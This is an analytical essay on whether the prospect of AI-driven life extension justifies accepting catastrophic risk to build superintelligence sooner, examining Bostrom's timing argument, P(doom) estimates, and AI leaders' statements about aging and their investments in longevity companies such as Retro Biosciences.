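# Life-Extension Hopes and the Case for Accelerating AGI

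## The claim and the ideas needed to judge it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. Some of the people who build and fund AI hope that such systems will cure disease and defeat aging in time to help people who are alive today. If AGI could save most of those who would otherwise die, then waiting for a safer version means more deaths, and living people may have reason to accept a high risk of catastrophe to get it sooner. The fullest statement of this argument is *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had spent much of his career warning about human extinction.

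Bostrom's argument starts from the roughly 170,000 people who die every day of disease, aging and other causes. *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (Ritchie and Mathieu, 2023), whose data now run to 2025, supports that figure, giving 63 million deaths for 2025, or about 172,600 a day. Bostrom then supposes that superintelligence would speed up medicine so much that doctors could cure all diseases and return old bodies to youthful health. In his success case, everyone's yearly risk of death is about 0.07%, that of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country. Across 8.2 billion people, that risk would still mean nearly 6 million deaths a year, mostly from accidents and other external causes. On this reckoning, each year of delay means about 57 million deaths that would otherwise not happen.

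The number is a high estimate, since it is right only if the treatments work on everyone and reach everyone. Partial success would lower it much more than a lag between AGI and the treatments would. If the treatments took ten years to develop, a one-year delay in AGI would still push them back by a year, and the people lost would be those who died in that extra year. But cancers caused only 18% of the world's 55 million deaths in 2019, according to Our World in Data's *Causes of death globally*, so a complete cure for cancer would still leave more than four-fifths of deaths, and the patients it saved would go on aging. The claim therefore depends on medicine that stops or reverses aging itself.

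The opposing claim is that AGI may kill everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that this outcome is close to certain, and they called for a worldwide ban on advanced AI. Bostrom reverses their title, writing that one could equally maintain that if nobody builds it, everyone dies. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (November 2026), wolajacy repeated Bostrom's line and added the worry that a pause would break the momentum of investment, which might be impossible to restart.

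Some people who do not want a ban also fear extinction from AI. In 2023 hundreds of AI researchers, along with the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, thinks such warnings are overblown because AI's successes in mathematics do not establish that it can keep improving itself without human direction. His doubt also applies to hopes for life extension, because if superintelligence is far off, so are both the danger and any longer lives it might bring.

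The two camps also disagree less than their slogans suggest. As Bostrom reads them, Yudkowsky and Soares seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. Bostrom often finds it worthwhile to pause briefly between building AGI and fully releasing it. Most of the disagreement is about how long to wait and how much risk to accept when the wait ends.

### Russian roulette and risky surgery

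Critics of the AI industry often compare it to a game of Russian roulette. Bove (2026) reported in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, accused governments of letting private companies play the game "with every human being on earth". Bostrom thinks the comparison is misplaced. He instead compares our situation to that of a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to have a bypass operation. The operation may kill the patient at once, but without it the disease will do so before long.

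Russian roulette and heart surgery can carry the same risk of death, yet it can make sense to refuse the game and accept the surgery, because the player was safe beforehand and the patient was not. One bullet in six chambers gives a risk of about 17%. A healthy player with 40 years left who pulls the trigger loses, on average, almost seven of those years and gains none. If a successful operation would give a heart patient with six months left another ten years, surgery with the same 17% risk gives an average of more than eight. Bostrom's main objection to the roulette comparison is that living people are in the patient's position, and he is right about that, because everyone now alive will die of something.

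The average living person has about 40 years left, whereas the surgery patient has six months. For the average person, a 17% risk of dying in exchange for ten extra years is barely worth taking (an average of 41.7 years against 40). The surgery analogy is therefore persuasive only if success brings a very large gain, and Bostrom assumes a life expectancy of about 1,400 years after a successful launch. How close medicine could come to that is a separate question from whether the analogy is logically sound.

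Another difference concerns who decides. In ordinary Russian roulette, players risk their own lives. Russell's complaint was that companies are risking everyone else's, and a dangerous baseline does not answer that complaint. The surgery comparison obscures the problem because we picture a patient who has consented. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. Haggstrom proposes that nobody should build superintelligence without the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. Jan Kulveit raised a related objection in the discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong. He said that a social planner schedules the operation without considering the patient's own wishes, such as that the world should not end or that it should stay understandable. Bostrom replied that people do have such wishes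 and that his paper covers some of them, such as care for children and parents.

The image also leaves out some possibilities. An operation ends in recovery or death, but another participant in that discussion raised a third outcome, in which whoever controls the AI keeps everyone else in permanent servitude. A heart patient may also have other treatments to try. Bostrom accepts this point, writing that the best launch date could be considerably later if effective anti-aging therapies came without AGI.

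The surgery image fits if the patient is each living person, since we are all mortal, but it fits badly if the patient is humanity, which is not dying. Ritchie and Mathieu count 132 million births in 2025, more than twice the number of deaths. Philosophers call these two ways of looking at it the person-affecting and impersonal views. On a person-affecting view, an outcome matters only through its effects on people who exist, or who will exist whatever we choose. On an impersonal view, the welfare of people who may never be born also counts. Extinction would cut short 8.2 billion lives, which matters on either view, but on an impersonal view the loss also includes every later generation, and a few decades of delay seem minor by comparison.

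Bostrom adopts the person-affecting view throughout his analysis and leaves the impersonal one to future work. In the LessWrong discussion, he said that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, though it might be one part of a more plausible whole. In the working paper, he writes that our life expectancy "becomes clear[ly]" higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon. But in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he calls this only "plausible" and warns in an opening note that any final judgment would have to include other important factors. He draws no policy recommendation from the models alone.

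### Measuring life and risk

To compare a danger now with extra life later, one needs a few quantities from medicine and economics.

**Mortality hazard** is the chance per year that a person now alive dies. If the hazard stays constant at h, remaining life expectancy is 1/h years. A constant hazard of 2.5% gives a life expectancy of 40 years, just as someone who rolls a 40-sided die once a year waits 40 years on average for a one. About half of a group with that hazard would die within 28 years, and 37% would still be alive after 40. Bostrom applies the same rule to the 0.07% hazard of healthy young adults to get his figure of 1,400 years.

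The real hazard, or yearly risk of death, is low in youth and climbs steeply in old age. A model with a constant hazard gets the average lifespan right but has people dying too early, so it overstates the harm of a short delay. For example, a constant hazard of 2.5% across 8.2 billion people would mean about 205 million deaths in the coming year, more than three times the actual number.

A **quality-adjusted life-year (QALY)** is a year of life weighted by how good it is. Health economists usually give a year in full health a weight of 1, so ten years at a weight of 0.7 make seven QALYs. Bostrom uses the idea more loosely. Some of his calculations assume that life after AGI is two or ten times as good as life now. On the medical scale, a tenfold improvement is possible only for someone whose life now rates 0.1 or less. For everyone else, the tenfold figure must include goods beyond health,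 such as great abundance.

**The discount rate** is the yearly rate at which future life-years count for less. At 3%, a year of life a century from now is worth about a twentieth of a year today. Even an endless life is worth only about 33 of today's years at that rate, so a low discount rate can remove most of the appeal of living for a thousand years. The rate here covers only impatience. The chance of dying before reaching the later years is already included in the hazard, so including it in the discount rate would count it twice.

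**P(doom)** is the probability that AI kills everyone. With 8.2 billion people alive, a P(doom) of 10% corresponds to 820 million deaths on average, although in the simple version of the idea AI kills either everyone or no one. Bostrom uses the term in this narrow sense, and in his simplest model launching the AI lengthens the average life at any P(doom) below about 97%.

Most published figures measure something else. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 who answered that version of the question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, which is higher because a minority gave high answers. Individual estimates range from almost zero to almost certainty. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cautions that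 many give no time frame and that "doom" may mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or some wider catastrophe.

Recent estimates vary in the same way. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, reported that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, gave a 10% chance that AI kills all humans within ten years but called current risks low. The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that we all die because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, also says 50%, but his figure is conditional and covers a broader outcome. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarizes it as the chance that things end disastrously if developers press ahead as fast as they can.

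None of these can be used directly in Bostrom's formula, which requires the probability that everyone dies if someone launches superintelligence on a particular date. To convert the survey answer, one would have to exclude futures in which humans survive without power, which lowers it, and futures in which superintelligence never arrives, which raises it. Nobody knows which correction is larger. The survivors without power also pose a separate problem, because they might never receive the life-extending medicine that justified the risk.

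### A sound argument and an unbiased decision

People often judge whether the argument is sound using evidence about a separate question, whether a personal hope of longer life distorts the decisions of the people who build AI.

People can question the motives for urging caution about AGI as easily as the motives for urging speed. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling on AI companies to slow the improvement of their models, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly backed it. In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, the veteran AGI researcher Goertzel (2026) analyzed the appeal as a case of self-deception. In *The men building AI want us to fear it*, Samrat X and Sharma (2026) allowed that the leaders' reasons might be self-serving but added that dismissing the danger could still be catastrophic. If a selfish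 motive were enough to refute a position, it would refute calls to slow down as well as calls to speed up.

Suppose the argument is sound and living people should accept a P(doom) of up to 30%. A developer who longs for the treatments could still decide badly by reading ambiguous evidence as a 20% risk and launching, when a disinterested reader would have put the risk at 40%. Now suppose the argument fails, perhaps because future generations matter far more than a person-affecting view allows. A developer who has no interest in living longer and follows the argument in good faith still does the wrong thing.

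Haggstrom criticizes Bostrom's reasoning for leaving out consent and future people, and separately accuses Amodei of motivated reasoning. He suspects that Amodei is motivated by glory and ambition, and doesn't mention a wish to live longer. Bostrom also lists glory, profit and influence among the reasons some people might have for speeding up AGI. A developer's hurry is therefore not in itself evidence that they are motivated by hopes of a longer life. Someone who badly wants to live for centuries might not even want to hurry, since they also have more to lose from a launch that kills everyone.

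The two questions do overlap, because both involve P(doom). No one can measure it the way an actuary measures mortality, and some of the best-informed estimates come from people who work at the companies whose plans depend on it. If their hopes bias those estimates, the remedy is to rerun the same calculation with an estimate from people who have less at stake.

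## What AI leaders say about aging and death

Before asking whether hopes of a longer life sway a developer, we need to know whether the developer has such hopes. AI leaders often talk about medicine, but they make three different claims. They may predict that AI will cure diseases or, more boldly, that it will slow or reverse aging. They may also say that they themselves expect or want to live longer because of it. Only those who make this last claim have declared a personal stake.

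A person can hold one of these claims without holding another. A man of 80 can firmly believe that AI will defeat aging by 2060 and expect no benefit himself, while someone who doubts that anyone will ever defeat aging can still hope that AI finds a treatment for a disease that runs in his family. A developer's silence about benefiting personally is weak evidence either way, since developers age like everyone else and would benefit from a success whether or not they mention it.

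### Cures for other people

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind and the drug-discovery company Isomorphic Labs, talks mostly about disease. In April 2025 he told the television program 60 Minutes, as VentureBeat quotes him, that "one day maybe we can cure all disease" with the help of AI. CBS News' *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary* reported his belief that the end of disease could be within reach in the next decade, a date he had himself offered only as a possibility. Business Today's headline, *AI could eradicate all disease in just 10 years* (2025), was less tentative still. In June 2026 the blurb for a different interview, *The AI Breakthrough That Will Change Everything* (2026), said Hassabis believes AI will help cure every disease on Earth within a decade, which moved the deadline back by more than a year.

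His own explanation of his career has little to do with lifespan. He told CBS that he had been fascinated since childhood by the biggest questions, such as the nature of consciousness and reality, and that he built AI as a tool for answering them. He told Fortune (2026) that DeepMind's mission was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. He also said that he sleeps little and works a "second day" from 10 p.m. to 4 a.m. This is only weak evidence that he isn't focused on guarding his health, since many people who want to live long sleep badly.

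Dario Amodei's reasons are more personal. He went to Princeton to become a theoretical physicist. His father died in 2006 after a long illness. In a July 2025 interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), Amodei said that the death helped convince him to move into biology. Within three or four years of his father's death, the cure rate for the illness rose from 50% to roughly 95%. Amodei eventually turned to AI because he had come to think that biology's problems were too complex for human researchers to solve alone.

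Amodei said that whoever found the cure saved many lives, and could have saved more by finding it a few years earlier. Bostrom makes the same point about nearly all deaths. But Amodei told the story to explain why he gets so angry when people call him a "doomer". He warns about the risks of AI even though he knows that people die when progress is slow.

Amodei would have this motive to speed up medicine even if he didn't expect it to extend his own life. Grief might also distort a person's judgment of risk, perhaps more than self-interest would. Kantrowitz came close to suggesting this when he asked whether Amodei's desire for impact might lead him to speed up AI and underrate the chance that nobody can control it. Amodei replied that he had warned about the dangers more than anyone else in the industry, and that he would call for slowing down a lot if models advanced by a few years while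 the methods for steering them stayed the same. He called for a slowdown fourteen months later.

Within two days, the press was retelling the story imprecisely. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*, a Fortune article first drafted with generative AI, wrote that the death had given Amodei a "humanistic sense of the benefit of this technology". In the transcript, Amodei uses nearly the same words to complain that some of those who cheer for acceleration lack such a sense.

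AI companies also have a commercial reason to talk about cures. In June 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, spoke at the groundbreaking of a data center in Michigan and called it a place where "cancer gets cured", according to the profile that accompanies *OpenAI's Sam Altman trusts AI will treat most diseases by 2035* (2026). He was more careful in the interview, with the journalist Kara Swisher for CNN. When Swisher recalled his forecast that AI would cure, or at least treat, most diseases by 2035, he settled for "treat, mitigate, something like that". He said he had to rely on biologists and drug companies because the subject was far outside his expertise. Swisher asked whether the health goals were just marketing, and he answered that health was probably among the top three uses of ChatGPT but only one of OpenAI's goals.

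Altman also discusses Alzheimer's disease in The Sunday Paper's *OpenAI's Sam Altman on Using AI to Help Alzheimer's Research*, where he announces a pledge of research money from the OpenAI Foundation and describes how AI might speed up diagnosis, treatment and even a cure. He is in his early forties, decades younger than most Alzheimer's patients, so he presumably hopes to help them.

### Defeating aging itself

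Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) gives the most detailed forecast from the head of an AI company. Amodei argues that more than half of the progress in biology comes from a small number of discoveries, roughly one a year, such as gene editing and genome sequencing. He thinks powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, because they seem to depend more on talented people than on long experiments. Biology would then make the next 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years. He does not predict a century of progress in one year, because cells and animals take time to grow and some experiments must follow others.

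From this he derives a list of what medicine might achieve, including ending most cancer and preventing Alzheimer's. The last item is doubling the human lifespan to about 150 years. He reasons that life expectancy nearly doubled in the 20th century, from about 40 to about 75, so a compressed 21st century might double it again. He concedes that slowing aging is a different task from preventing the childhood deaths that kept the old average low. He writes that once the human lifespan is 150 years, people might reach longevity escape velocity, the point at which medicine adds more than one year of life expectancy per year. Most people now alive could then live as long as they want.

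Amodei qualifies this heavily. He does not guarantee that escape velocity is biologically possible, and he notes that researchers might double the lifespan without knowing it, since they could not observe a treatment's full effect within a decade. His five-to-ten-year estimate starts when powerful AI arrives, not when he published the essay. Such qualifications are easily lost in summary. The headline of PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans* omits two conditions that, according to the article, he gave at Davos in January 2025. He said that a doubling was "not at all crazy" if AI could do a century's work in biology in five to ten years and if a century of ordinary research would have doubled the lifespan.

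By January 2026, Amodei also saw longer life as a possible source of trouble. *The Adolescence of Technology* lists rapid advances in biology among the indirect effects of AI that could go badly wrong. He still hopes these advances will be positive, but he finds the risks of uploading, which means running a copy of a particular brain on a computer, "disquieting".

Amodei, who was 41 when he published the 2024 essay, would be among the people who might live as long as they want, but he says little about this. Near the end, he imagines how moved people will be to see their ideals come true and mentions in passing that benefiting personally from the new technologies "will certainly be amazing". When he writes about who might live without disease, he has his friends' children in mind. These passages are weak evidence of a personal stake, much weaker than someone who saw only headlines about his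 forecast of 150-year lives might expect.

Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, took up aging before the current AI boom. National Geographic recounts that in 2013 he funded a Google division called Calico to work on it, and that Time asked on its cover whether Google could solve death. The phrase was Time's. Page told the magazine that curing cancer would add only about three years to average life expectancy, so it was a smaller advance than people imagine. His argument is about populations, and someone with no interest in his own lifespan could make it.

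### Wanting to live longer oneself

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer who joined Google in 2012, has predicted since 1999 that AI will match human intelligence by 2029. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he set 2045 as the date of the singularity, when people would multiply their intelligence by merging with machines. In 2016 he told Playboy that medicine would reach longevity escape velocity around 2029. In June 2024 he told the Observer that he expected it in the early 2030s, a few years later than his earlier forecast. He also said that his first plan was to stay alive until then, and that he took about 80 pills a day to do so. Kurzweil was born in 1948 and would be in his eighties by then, so he has a personal stake in the forecast. He does not decide when Google releases its models, so his hopes can affect launch decisions only through his influence on other people.

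Peter Thiel, an investor and early backer of DeepMind, has been almost as open. Fortune (2023) reports that he gave money to longevity research in 2006 and predicted better health and longevity "for all". In a 2009 essay for the Cato Institute, he wrote that he opposed "the ideology of the inevitability of the death of every individual". In 2014 he told Bloomberg that he was taking human growth hormone and planned to live to 120. He did not mention AI in the 2006 prediction or the growth hormone remark, so further evidence is needed to show that fear of death explains his investments in AI.

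Google's other founder, Sergey Brin, has a narrower personal stake. He wrote in 2008 that he carried a mutation that greatly raises the risk of Parkinson's disease, which his mother already had. Estimates of his lifetime risk ranged from 20% to 80%. He said the knowledge gave him a chance to adjust his life and support research while he was still healthy. An AI that cured Parkinson's could therefore help him greatly even if it did nothing about aging. But his remark was about genetic testing, and he made it long before he returned to daily work on Google's AI models in 2023.

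Altman's views are the hardest of these leaders' to determine because his remarks support several readings. Fight Aging!'s *Background on the Funding of Retro Biosciences* (2023) dates his interest in longevity to about 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI. He had become curious about "young blood" research, in which scientists sewed young and old mice together so that they shared a blood system. In 2018 he told MIT Technology Review that he was pretty sure people would digitize minds in his lifetime, and said, "I assume my brain will be uploaded to the cloud". He had joined the waiting list of Nectome, a startup that hoped to preserve brains for that purpose. Fortune (2018) counted him among its 25 paying customers, although Nectome was not yet selling the service and waiting-list deposits were refundable.

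Altman stated his personal interest most clearly in 2023, when Business Insider reported that he hoped to someday use the therapies of Retro Biosciences, a company he had invested in that aims to add ten years to healthy human life. He was also taking the diabetes drug metformin as part of his longevity regimen. In the CNN interview, he said that a research project with Retro had shown how AI could push the science years ahead. Altman is therefore building a technology that may speed up a treatment he would like to take.

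But the treatment he describes is modest. Retro works partly on cellular reprogramming, switching on certain genes to return aged cells to a younger state. Altman told Swisher that it might not extend life at all and might only keep people healthy for longer. When she asked whether his interest came from wanting to live longer or from science fiction, he said "kind of all of the above", then returned to the idea that most diseases are diseases of age. Even if Retro added ten years of life, that would be too little to justify the gamble that Bostrom's 1,400 years might justify.

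### Leaders who doubt that people should live forever

In October 2025, Altman told Mathias Döpfner, the head of the publisher Axel Springer, that he does not want to live forever. Windows Central's *Forever seems like a long time* quotes him as saying that progress "requires death and turnover and new people". He wanted a long healthy life and a short decline at the end. MD MEETS still published the conversation, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, with "Immortality" in its full title. Gizmodo had made the same mistake in 2023, when it described Retro's goal of adding ten healthy years and wrote that Altman was interested in living forever, or at least longer than researchers think possible. Altman called that idea a "caricature", Business Insider reported.

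The dates only loosely support the idea that Altman moved from an early wish for digital immortality to acceptance of death. CNN posted the Swisher interview in May 2026, but Altman says in it that ChatGPT is coming up on three years old, so they must have recorded it in the second half of 2025, close to the time he spoke to Döpfner. The two conversations are evidence of his views in a single period. His 2018 remark about the cloud may also have been a quip, since he made it as an assumption about where technology was going and didn't say how much he wanted it.

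Döpfner had raised the subject with Elon Musk in March 2022. Musk, who founded the AI company xAI the following year, answered that people should not try to live for a really long time. He said most people never change their minds, so society would be stuck with old ideas if they did not die. He has since become more hopeful about the science. At Davos in January 2026, he called aging a very solvable problem and said people would probably find ways to extend life and perhaps reverse aging. He added that he had spent little time on the subject, and he repeated his worry that society might ossify if people lived for very long. His comments show that someone can expect AI-era medicine to extend life and still have misgivings about it.

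Denials deserve some caution too. Swisher reminded Altman of the familiar picture of Silicon Valley men who want to live forever and called much of it selfish, so an executive who did want to live for centuries would have good reason to keep quiet about it. But if both admissions and denials count as signs of the wish, the theory is impossible to refute. It is fairer to take Altman at his word that he would like to be healthy for longer but does not want to live forever.

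### How the hope reached AI circles

The idea that machines might soon save living people from death is older than the companies these men run. It comes largely from transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome their biological limits. In 1988 the philosopher Max More and a friend who wrote as Tom Morrow started a magazine called *Extropy*. The Extropians, who gathered around the magazine and later its email list, discussed life extension, mind uploading and superintelligence as parts of a single program. Bostrom and Yudkowsky both wrote to that list in the 1990s.

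Kurzweil's books then brought these ideas to a much larger public, and a series of conferences brought enthusiasts together with wealthy people. The Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, helped organize the first Singularity Summit at Stanford in May 2006. Kurzweil, Bostrom, Yudkowsky, More and Thiel took part. Hassabis and Shane Legg, who were then starting DeepMind, spoke at the 2010 summit in San Francisco, partly because they hoped to meet Thiel. Hassabis got Thiel's attention by talking about chess at a party at Thiel's house, and Thiel's venture fund became one of DeepMind's first investors. In 2012 Kurzweil approached Page about money for a company of his own, and Page persuaded him to join Google instead. Altman wrote in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had gotten many people interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical to the decision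 to start OpenAI.

People who hoped to abolish death knew several founders of the AI companies and sometimes funded their work, but the founders did not necessarily share that hope. Hassabis went to the summit to find an investor. Amodei traces his own path through physics and biology, and in *Machines of Loving Grace* he objects to the "sci-fi" tone in which a small community discusses the future and to leaders who talk like prophets.

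People who hoped to defeat aging held different views of risk. In *Staring into the Singularity*, an essay from the late 1990s, Yudkowsky raged against a world in which 150,000 people die every day, and he wanted superintelligence as soon as possible. A few years later he concluded that a superintelligence would probably destroy humanity unless its makers first solved the problem of giving it the right goals. He still hated death, and wrote bitterly about it after his younger brother died in 2004. Bostrom was also warning in his academic work that new technologies might wipe out humanity when he published *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant* in 2005, an allegory of aging in which a kingdom wrongly resigns itself to a dragon that eats thousands of people a day. His 2026 paper starts from the same daily death toll that Yudkowsky once gave as a reason to build superintelligence quickly.

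## Investments in longevity companies

An investment in a company that fights aging seems like better evidence of what someone wants than a remark in an interview, because talking takes little commitment. But headlines rarely give enough detail to judge the investment. To know how large someone's stake is, we need to know who paid, how much and when, whether the money was their own or belonged to a company or fund, and what it bought.

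Peter Thiel gave to the Methuselah Foundation, a longevity charity that wants to make "90 the new 50 by 2030" (Greenfield, 2025, *Sam Altman-backed AI biotech announces $1 billion for its lofty goal*). A donor gets no money back, so the gift is fairly good evidence that he wanted the research to succeed. In 2026 his venture firm, Founders Fund, led an investment in NewLimit, a company that tries to make old cells young again. This is much weaker evidence of Thiel's own hopes, because a venture firm invests largely other people's money and aims to earn them a profit.

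### Altman and Retro Biosciences

Sam Altman's funding of Retro Biosciences, which aims to add ten healthy years to human life, is the clearest case of the head of an AI company spending his own money on longevity. Retro's chief executive, Joe Betts-LaCroix, had been a part-time partner at Y Combinator, the startup incubator that Altman used to run. In 2020 researchers reported that they could partly rejuvenate old mice by replacing their blood plasma with salt water and a common protein. According to Fight Aging!, Altman phoned Betts-LaCroix about the study and offered to fund a company. Betts-LaCroix was already working on cellular reprogramming, and Altman suggested that he pursue both.

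Retro announced in April 2022 that it had $180 million but did not say who had provided it. Almost a year later, MIT Technology Review's *The Download* (2023) revealed that all of it came from Altman. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Founder Sam Altman Invests $180 Million in Life-Extension Startup* reports that Retro had worried his name might be a distraction. In 2021 Altman had also put $375 million into Helion, which is trying to generate electricity from nuclear fusion. Prakash (2023), in *The tech mogul who gave the world ChatGPT is investing $180 million*, quotes him as saying that he "basically just took all my liquid net worth" and put it into the two companies. About a third of that money went to Retro. His liquid net worth did not include shares in private companies that he could not easily sell.

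Altman's investment also gave him influence at Retro. Ye (2026) reports in *Retro Biosciences*, a profile for the investment firm Contrary, that the board consists of Betts-LaCroix and Altman, who meet weekly to review the lab's progress. Altman is therefore much more closely involved in the work than most startup investors.

Reports of Retro's later fundraising are less reliable. In January 2025, Greenfield wrote that the company was raising $1 billion, some of it from Altman, to pay for trials of three drugs. In December, STAT (2025) obtained slides in which Retro estimated that it would be worth $5 billion. But in May 2026, Retro Biosciences' *Next Phase* (2026) announced only the "initial close" of a round led by 4P Capital, at a valuation of $1.8 billion before the new investment. Retro did not disclose how much it had raised. Even if it had raised the full $1 billion, the company would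 have been worth $2.8 billion, well below the $5 billion on the slides.

A trade report from October 2026 gives Retro's total funding as more than $1.18 billion, and the job site Simplify repeats the figure. It appears to be the sum of Altman's original $180 million and the $1 billion that Retro had hoped to raise.

In May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk's lawyer showed the court a list of Altman's holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. The Star's *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) reports that his stake in Retro was worth $258 million at the end of 2025, compared with $1.7 billion for Helion and $633 million for the payments company Stripe. Forbes put his fortune at about $4 billion, so Retro made up roughly 6% of it and Helion more than 40%. He has no direct equity in OpenAI.

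Retro has one drug in human trials, a pill called RTR242. Cells break down worn-out proteins in acidic compartments called lysosomes. These lose acidity with age, and damaged proteins build up. RTR242 is meant to restore the acidity so that brain cells can clear the proteins associated with Alzheimer's disease. The first trial began in late 2025 in Adelaide, Australia, and Longevity.Technology's *Retro Bio commences first-in-human trial* describes it as a randomized, placebo-controlled study in healthy volunteers. Ye reports that eight people had received the drug in December 2025 and that Retro hoped to publish results in the third quarter of 2026. No results appeared to be public by early December 2026.

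Good results would still be a long way from ten extra years of life. A study of healthy volunteers can show which doses people tolerate and whether the drug changes chemical signs of cell recycling. To learn whether the drug slows Alzheimer's, Retro would have to test it in patients. According to Lifespan.io's *Retro Biosciences*, the first patients the company has in mind have the early-onset, inherited form.

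Retro's other projects are further behind. It hoped to start human trials in 2026 of a treatment that replaces the brain's aging immune cells with young ones. A treatment that makes new blood stem cells from a patient's own cells should follow in 2027. The project closest to reversing aging in the body is partial reprogramming, in which doctors would expose cells to the rejuvenating genes only briefly so they keep their identity. Retro had not begun human trials of partial reprogramming by May 2026. Another company, Life Biosciences, has since reported early results from three glaucoma patients, according to The Biotech Times' *Life Biosciences reports Phase 1 ER-100 data in glaucoma* (2026).

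### The protein model that OpenAI built with Retro

OpenAI has also helped Retro with its research. Four proteins, called the Yamanaka factors after the Japanese scientist who discovered their effect, can together turn an adult cell back into a stem cell. Fewer than one cell in a thousand usually converts, and the process can take three weeks or more. Better versions of the proteins are hard to find. Two of the four, SOX2 and KLF4, are chains of 317 and 513 amino acids, which allows far more variants than any laboratory could make.

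OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research* (2025) explains how OpenAI and Retro used a language model to search for better versions of proteins. OpenAI took a scaled-down version of GPT-4o, a general model, and trained it further, mostly on protein sequences. It added written descriptions and the sequences of related proteins to many of the examples, so that a scientist could ask the finished model, GPT-4b micro, for a protein with particular properties. Retro's scientists asked it for new versions of the protein SOX2 and tested them on human skin and connective-tissue cells.

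More than 30% of the suggestions beat the natural protein at switching on markers that show a cell is becoming a stem cell, even though they differed from it by more than 100 amino acids on average. The success rate in conventional searches is usually below 10%. For KLF4, close to 50% of the suggestions succeeded, while experts who had earlier changed the protein by hand succeeded once in 19 attempts. When Retro combined the best versions of both proteins, some of these markers rose more than fiftyfold.

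This is an impressive piece of protein design, but the fiftyfold increase was in markers of how readily a cell turns into a stem cell, which is different from making an old cell work like a young one. The increase also starts from a very low base, since ten days into the experiment Retro could not detect the later markers at all in cells treated with the natural proteins. Using the proteins inside the body is risky because a heart cannot work if its cells have become stem cells, and poorly controlled reprogramming has caused tumors in mice. The most direct use is outside the body, where Retro needs to make stem cells from older patients for its planned cell therapies. In a test with cells from three donors over 50, more than 30% of the cells began to show the markers within a week.

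One experiment did look at DNA damage, a feature of aging. Retro's scientists damaged the DNA of human cells with a chemotherapy drug and found fewer breaks in cells that had received the redesigned proteins. If the proteins had no effect, differences as large as those reported would occur by chance 1% to 4% of the time. The evidence is suggestive but limited to cells in a dish.

The collaboration creates a conflict of interest, because OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, owns part of Retro. OpenAI discloses his investment in a note at the end of its article and says that its research team formed the collaboration, which implies that he did not arrange it. OpenAI also states in the note that GPT-4b micro is not broadly available. Retro therefore used a tool that its competitors could not buy, although OpenAI published an account of the method and results. OpenAI has since offered help to biologists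 more widely. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (April 2026) reported on GPT-Rosalind, the first of a series of models for the life sciences.

Politicians have been more interested in Helion than in Retro. In a May 2026 letter to Altman that does not mention Retro, the House Oversight Committee (2026) asked for OpenAI's policies on conflicts of interest. The committee cited press reports that Altman had proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion, at a price that would have raised Helion's value more than sixfold.

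Altman testified in the Musk case that he stays out of discussions where he might have a conflict of interest, Outlook Business reports. OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, told the court that Altman had been "forthright" about his ties to other companies, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman’s Investments Face Scrutiny From Oversight Committee*. The board that briefly removed Altman in 2023, which did not include Taylor, had complained that it knew too little about those ties.

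Altman can deal with the financial conflict by recusing himself and letting someone else at OpenAI decide whether to build a model for Retro. If he also hopes to live longer and that hope affects his judgment, recusal would not solve the problem. The hope would bear on when OpenAI releases its most powerful models, and the chief executive can hardly recuse himself from that decision.

### Calico, Altos Labs, NewLimit and Unity

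Calico, which Google started to research aging, is now a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet. According to Ye, it had received at least $3.5 billion in funding by January 2025, some of it from its partner, the drug company AbbVie. This was corporate money, so it is poor evidence of how much Larry Page or Sergey Brin would personally give up for a longer life. It was also a small sum for Alphabet, which had more than $50 billion in capital spending in 2024 alone, mostly on servers and data centers.

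Calico has had little clinical success so far. Its first drug, for the nerve disease ALS, failed in a trial in January 2025. In November 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration gave a special designation to another of its drugs to speed up development, but that drug is meant to treat only one disease, an inherited kidney disease.

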